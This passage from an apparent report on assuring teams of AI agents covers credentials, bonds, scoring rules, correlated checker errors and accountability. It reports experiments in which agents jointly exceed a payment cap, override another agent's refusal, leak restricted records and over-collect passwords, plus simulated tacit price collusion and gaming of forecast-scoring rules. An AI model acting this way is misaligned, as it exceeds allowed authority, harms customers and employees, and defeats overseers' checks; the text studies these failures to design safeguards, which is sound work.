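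The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, so there was little to gain from manipulation, but a planner shouldn't assume that will last. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much money a buyer puts at risk. An agent could earn a good reputation on one-dollar jobs and then cheat on a job worth $10,000. The company should limit the value of any single job according to the evidence it has about the agent, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* also recommends for agents with low trust.

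### How expensive a false claim has to be

Tests, records and bonds all make it costlier to pass for a reliable agent. Mittal's appendix states how costly it has to be before planners can tell good providers from bad. As before, *g* is what a provider gains from passing as reliable. Let *c*_H be what a reliable provider spends to obtain a credential, and *c*_H + *c* what an unreliable one would have to spend. Honest and false claims can separate if and only if

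*c*_H ≤ *g* and *c* > *g* − *c*_H

The first part means that the credential is worth its cost to a reliable provider. The second means that an unreliable provider's total cost, *c*_H + *c*, exceeds what it would gain. The gain must therefore lie between the two costs. If the credential costs a reliable provider nothing, the condition reduces to *c* > *g*, the form Mittal uses in the main text.

Suppose passing the 8-out-of-10 test as reliable is worth $370 to a provider, and each attempt has a fixed fee. An agent with a reliability of 0.92 needs 1.04 attempts on average to pass, while one with 0.55 needs about ten. With a fee of $100, the provider of the stronger agent expects to spend $104 and the provider of the weaker one about $1,004, so only the first applies. Any fee between $37 and $355 has the same effect. Below $37, the weaker agent's provider also keeps trying until it passes, and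 above $355, neither provider applies.

If the weaker agent has a reliability of 0.85, it passes 82% of the time. It also gains less from being mistaken for a 0.92 agent, say $70. The fee then has to be between $57 and $67, and nobody setting it would know the numbers well enough to hit that range. A longer test would widen the range.

It also matters who pays for the tests. If the company pays $5 for every challenge contract, it still learns from the results, but even a weak provider earns money from being tested and so has no reason to stay away.

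The condition makes separation possible but does not guarantee it, because there are also equilibria in which planners ignore the credential and so no provider buys it. Mittal considers these unstable, since only a good provider could gain by obtaining the credential, and planners should therefore eventually notice what it means. In his simulation, with the same assumed reliabilities as before, most providers overclaimed when *c* was below *g*, and almost none did once it was above. He accepts that it may be impossible to raise *c* far enough where nobody can check the answers or where providers can discard their identities.

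### Bonds and who decides on them

A bond directly raises the cost of a false claim. The provider deposits money and forfeits some of it whenever the company finds an error. Suppose the rival earns an extra $0.37 per job by passing as reliable, and the company checks one job in ten, which exposes an error in 4.5% of the rival's jobs. The false claim would then be unprofitable if the rival forfeited more than $8.22 for each error found.

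Contract Checker gets 8% wrong, so the same rule would cost it about $0.07 per job. An honest provider accepts this cost so that its description will be believed. If the company checked half the jobs, it could lower the forfeit to $1.64 per error without changing Contract Checker's cost per job. More checking therefore allows a smaller deposit, which helps small providers that can't afford to tie up much money.

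Bonds also give buyers a reason to cheat, because a company that receives the forfeit could declare a correct list wrong. Somebody neutral therefore has to decide. The developers of a system called AgentChain describe an automatic procedure for this in another post in the discussion of *ERC-8004*. The client deposits the payment and the worker deposits collateral. After the worker returns its result, anyone watching can dispute it. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, and whoever is wrong about that step loses their deposit.

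This is suited to computations that always give the same answer when repeated. It could show that a worker didn't run the program it promised to run. But Contract Checker can run the right program without a faulty step and still assign an obligation to the wrong party. For that kind of error, the company and the provider need a person who reads contracts, whose fee may exceed the $5 in dispute. A practical compromise is to agree on an arbitrator in advance, send them only a random sample of disputes, and set larger forfeits to make up for the disputes that aren't sent.

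### Paying for an accurate forecast

A planner can also reward a provider for stating its reliability accurately. Suppose the provider states a probability *q* that its result will be right, and the company pays it, in dollars,

10 × (1 − (*o* − *q*)²)

where *o* is 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is a quadratic scoring rule, the Brier score turned into a payment. If the true probability is *p*, the expected squared error is

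*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The provider's statement doesn't affect the last term. The first term is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the provider's expected payment is highest when it states the true probability. The rival, with *p* = 0.55, expects about $7.53 if it states 0.55 and $5.93 if it states 0.95.

This works only if the payment is all the provider cares about, but usually a higher forecast also wins more work. If each additional percentage point brings the provider two cents in extra business, it does best by overstating its reliability by ten points, because the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. Making the payment ten times larger would reduce the exaggeration to one point, but the company would then pay up to $100 for a forecast about a $5 job.

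The rule on its own also rewards deliberate failure. A provider that states 0 and returns a blank page collects the full $10. The company therefore has to pay extra for correct results, enough that a provider never earns more by failing on purpose.

An honest but overconfident provider loses money under the rule until it learns to correct its forecasts. It learns to predict what the company counts as correct. If the company's reader tends to accept fluent but wrong summaries, the provider does best by forecasting the probability that the reader will accept the summary, and it can raise that probability by making its agent's mistakes harder to notice.

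## Testing the assembled team as a whole

Even if agents A and C have both passed long tests and every statement on their cards is true, the company still doesn't know how well they will review a contract together. That depends on whether C notices the kind of mistake A makes, what C does with information it gets from A, and whether the two together stay within limits that each obeys separately. Neither provider could put this information on a card, because it depends on both agents.

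### When two checkers miss the same fault

Multiplying reliabilities along a chain assumes independent errors, and the same assumption makes a second checker look better than it is. Suppose two agents check a list of obligations, and each misses a certain share of the faults, *p* for one and *q* for the other. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

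If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0 and 1% of faults get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100. The second catches 90 of those if ρ is 0, but only 45 if ρ is 0.5.

Agents that run on the same model are likely to make correlated errors because they learned from the same text and have the same gaps. A contract might state a duty inside a definition, such as "'Delivery' means arrival at the buyer's warehouse before noon". A model that overlooks this duty when it extracts obligations will probably overlook it again when told to check the extraction. It may also judge its own work too leniently. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that models judging summaries prefer text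 they generated themselves. It also cites a pilot study in which a team with one model in all three roles gained nothing.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured the effect of instructions alone by giving one model three personas. The advocate and the domain expert made nearly the same errors. The sceptic's errors differed more, but mainly on two of the four datasets.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. The last column below applies the formula to their correlations:

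| Pair of checkers | Correlation of errors | Missed by both, if each misses 10% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate and domain expert on one model | 0.86 | 8.7% | *More Debate, Same Evidence* |
| Sceptic and advocate on one model | 0.52 | 5.6% | *More Debate, Same Evidence* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (average pair) | 0.56 | 6.0% | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven families (average pair) | 0.39 | 4.5% | Kohli |
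| A leading model and a small open one (average pair) | 0.07 | 1.6% | Hossain and colleagues |

The tasks differed, so small differences between rows mean little. But agreement among several models is clearly weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, and fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since a third of the items came from those on which human annotators disagreed most.

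Whether two models share a developer is a poor guide to whether they fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Sharing a developer raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points, or 7 in a larger set of models. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

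A weaker model can therefore still be a good checker. The leading models in that study erred on about 11% of items and the small open models on 34%. By the formula, two leading models from different providers would both be wrong on about 5.3% of items, and a leading model paired with a small one on about 4.8%. But the second pair would disagree on about 35% of items instead of 11%, and somebody has to settle each disagreement.

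Mixing models also does not guarantee a better team. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that mixed two small models did worse than the better of the two single-model teams in six of eight comparisons. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between different models' scores ranged from −0.45 on one task to +0.50 on another, so a correlation measured on mathematics problems may be wrong for contracts.

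Instead of estimating ρ, the company can count the faults that both checkers miss. It could plant 200 faults in old lists of obligations and have both checkers look for them. If each checker misses 10% of the faults, both should miss the same fault about two times when their misses are independent and about eleven times when the correlation is 0.5. If the company accepted pairs with at most five shared misses, it would accept the independent pair 98% of the time and the correlated pair about 3% of the time.

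### Payments that together break a shared limit

A team can also fail when every member meets the standard on its own card. Ma and colleagues, whose routing experiment sent contracts to the wrong reviewer, also simulated a customer-service department in which five agents dealt in turn with one customer's complaints. Each agent could pay the customer up to $20 without approval. Company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforced the cap.

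In 47 of 60 runs across ten models (78%, 95% interval 66% to 87%), the agents' combined payments exceeded the cap, although each payment was within the $20 limit. In one run, the customer had already received exactly $40. The billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10, then the service-recovery agent saw the new total of $50 and paid $15. Not knowing about earlier payments explains only some of these failures. In about two thirds of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent that crossed it could see the previous total, but only one in eight had searched for the policy.

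The set-up encouraged overpayment. The simulated customer did not mention earlier payments, satisfaction scores rose when agents paid, and looking up the payment history took six minutes when each ticket allowed only six to ten. The 78% figure is therefore not a forecast for ordinary customer service.

The repair put the check in the software that issues payments. The software adds up what the customer has received from all agents that quarter and blocks any payment that would take the total above $40. In 20 new runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, the team never broke the cap. The 95% interval for the rate of violations still reaches 16%, but the agents can't overrule the software, which is a better reason for confidence than the 20 runs.

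An audit of the new runs found a different problem. Total spending stayed below the cap, but after the finance agent rejected a payment, another agent sometimes made it anyway under its own $20 authority.

### Information that passes through a delegate

In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, an employee asked an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant could read only a public directory, so it passed the question to a specialist agent in HR, finance or security, which could open the full record. In 70 of 90 runs (78%), the employee received restricted information, such as a colleague's performance rating or a supplier's sealed bid. The assistant was allowed to ask and the specialist was allowed to read the record, but neither determined what the employee was allowed to know.

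The specialist could question the agent that had delegated the task, and the reply would include the employee's identity and permissions. Specialists did so in only six runs, always after opening the record and never to ask about permissions.

Here too the researchers chose conditions in which a leak was likely. They told the specialist to give complete answers and to trust its colleague, and no software restricted which parts of the record it could pass on. The experiment still shows that searching for the exact secret text is a poor way to test for leaks. Such a search found only 32 of the 70, because the agents often paraphrased what they disclosed.

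The repair required every request to the specialist to include the employee's identity, the record in question and a list of the fields the employee may see. Trusted software supplied these from the login and the company's policy, and rejected any request without them. In 20 new runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, no restricted information reached the employee.

This retest is weaker evidence than the one for payments. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the ten models in the original 90 runs, so it has no earlier leak rate for comparison. The best of those models leaked in one of nine runs, and at that rate 20 clean runs would happen by chance about 9% of the time. All 20 answers counted as useful, but an answer needed only one relevant keyword to qualify.

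### What a description would need to include

With the right information, a planner could have foreseen both failures before hiring anybody. Five agents that may each pay $20 can pay $100 between them, which is more than $40. A specialist that can read sealed bids, and whose answers go to an employee who may not see them, can leak them. But only part of this information belongs on an agent's description:

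| Where the information belongs | To foresee a broken limit | To foresee a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | What it can spend or change, the most per action, and whether it consults an outside total first | What it can read, where it can send answers, and whether it filters them by the requester's permissions |
| The company's own records | The shared cap and the running total | Who may see what |
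| Each request | The customer or account concerned | The requester's identity and permissions |

The provider of a billing agent can't put the $40 cap on the agent's card, because the cap differs between customers. The provider can state that the agent makes payments of up to $20 and will accept a refusal from the customer's own ledger. An A2A extension could carry this statement.

### Abilities that no member has alone

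Suppose one agent can read contracts but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send email but has no access to contracts. Neither can leak a contract alone, but together they can. In the notation of preconditions and effects, one agent adds a fact that satisfies another's precondition, so the team can reach states that no member could reach alone. Teams are useful for the same reason, so a planner can't simply forbid such combinations. It needs a list of outcomes to avoid as well as a goal.

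Ma and colleagues found a real example when they audited logs from other researchers' systems. A request for one service's access token reached an agent with wider access to credentials, and that agent looked up the passwords for nine services. The team of agents later obtained the right token, but the passwords remained in its working record.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including "emergent agency", meaning goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack. Huang and colleagues later looked for such group effects in simulations. In one, agents selling in the same market came to keep prices high even though they had no channel for arranging it, and telling them not to collude often didn't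 stop them. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent these failures. Their scenarios were built to reveal such failures, so they are better evidence that the failures can happen than of how often they would.

A planner could also assemble a harmful team from members that are each acceptable. An agent that collects public facts about people, one that writes persuasive letters and one that sends bulk mail are all ordinary office tools, but together they could run a fraud. Each provider would see a harmless request and have no reason to refuse it.

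Screening every combination in advance is impractical for a large registry, since 1,000 agents form about 166 million groups of three. Providers could ask the planner what their work is for, but the planner could lie, and a truthful answer would reveal private business to each provider. A registry might notice a suspicious series of searches, unless the planner spread them over several registries.

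The planner's complete plan is the most promising thing to check, because no other document shows how the parts fit together. Checking it protects against a planner that accidentally creates a harmful combination, but not against an operator who wants one and can switch the check off. Limits on powerful single actions, such as payments and bulk mail, are more dependable against such an operator because they apply whatever team an agent is in.

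### Who answers for a team that no person chose

When a program picks a team's members, someone harmed by the team's work may find that nobody decided to hire the agent responsible. Responsibility can also be missing within the team. Ma and colleagues call this a "verification vacuum" and illustrate it with a difficult contract that passes between procurement, legal and finance. Each one's record points to another, and the contract is approved although nobody has reviewed it. They defined this risk but did not test it.

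One position is that the company running the planner should answer for everything the team does. It set the goal, granted the permissions and gets the benefit, and outsiders would know whom to approach. The objection is that the company couldn't inspect the agents, so it would pay for faults that only their providers could have found.

The alternative is to hold the provider of the faulty agent responsible, since the provider can repair the agent and would then have a reason to. This works when one agent plainly broke a promise, but not in the payment experiment, where every provider could show that its agent had stayed within $20. It also requires knowing which agent was at fault, and Ma and colleagues cite research in which even strong models could not reliably identify it. In one of their own runs, the log recorded a failure against the billing agent, although a different agent had written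 the reply and closed the ticket.

The planner's developer is arguably responsible too, because its software made the choice, and so is a marketplace that admitted the agents and took a fee. But the developer may not know the company's spending cap, and the work never passes through a registry.

Proposals for governing agents mostly concern the evidence any of these positions would need. Ma and colleagues point to work by Chan and colleagues on making agents' activities visible, by South and colleagues on authenticated delegation (a verifiable record of who authorised an agent to act), and by Kolt on analysing agents through the relation between a principal and the agent acting for it. Such records would show who gave which instruction, but people would still have to agree on who pays.

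The strongest case is for holding the company responsible to outsiders and letting it recover its losses from any provider that broke a promise. In both experiments, the providers lacked information that the company had, namely its cap and its list of who may see what, so only the company could easily have prevented the failure. This also fits Singh's rule that a debtor remains responsible after delegating a commitment. This is an argument about who should be responsible, and courts may decide otherwise.

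### An acceptance procedure

Before the team starts work, the company can put it through five steps. The last four cost almost nothing in fees, so they make sense even for a single contract. In that case, the company should skip the trial and have a person read the finished review instead.

1. **Run a trial on known cases.** Forty contracts that the company's lawyers have already reviewed would cost $400 with A and C. If their descriptions are accurate and their errors independent, they should get about 33 right. Fewer than 28 would happen only about 2.5% of the time, so a result that low suggests that something goes wrong between them. The set should include sound contracts. In *The More the Better?* (2026), a team checking financial documents caught more hidden defects than a single agent on two of four models, but raised more false alarms on three. The company should also read what the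 agents send each other. In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, 96 of 150 runs misreported the status of a discount somewhere along the way, and later agents caught 60 of these before the customer saw them. A test of the final email alone would have missed those 60.

2. **Combine the permissions.** List everything that any member can read and every place to which any member can send information. Assume that anything on the first list can reach anywhere on the second unless software prevents it. Then ask the team for something the requester may not see, and look for paraphrases as well as exact text.

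3. **Add up the limits.** If the members' individual limits add up to more than the company's cap, every payment should go through one ledger that can refuse it. To test the ledger, set the running total just below the cap and ask each member in turn to pay. Also check that a payment one agent has refused can't go through another.

4. **Name a responsible person.** This person accepts the trial result, can stop the team and is the contact for anyone it harms. Every required check also needs one named owner, and the record should show the evidence that the owner examined, because a signature alone doesn't prove that a review took place.

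5. **Set a rule for replacing members.** A system like PANDA can replace a crashed agent automatically, but the newcomer may run on the same model as the agent that checks its work. It should get no wider permissions than its predecessor had, and a person should read the team's results until the new combination has passed the trial. Running totals must stay with the team. If the company counted payments separately for each agent, replacing one that had spent its $20 would make another $20 available.
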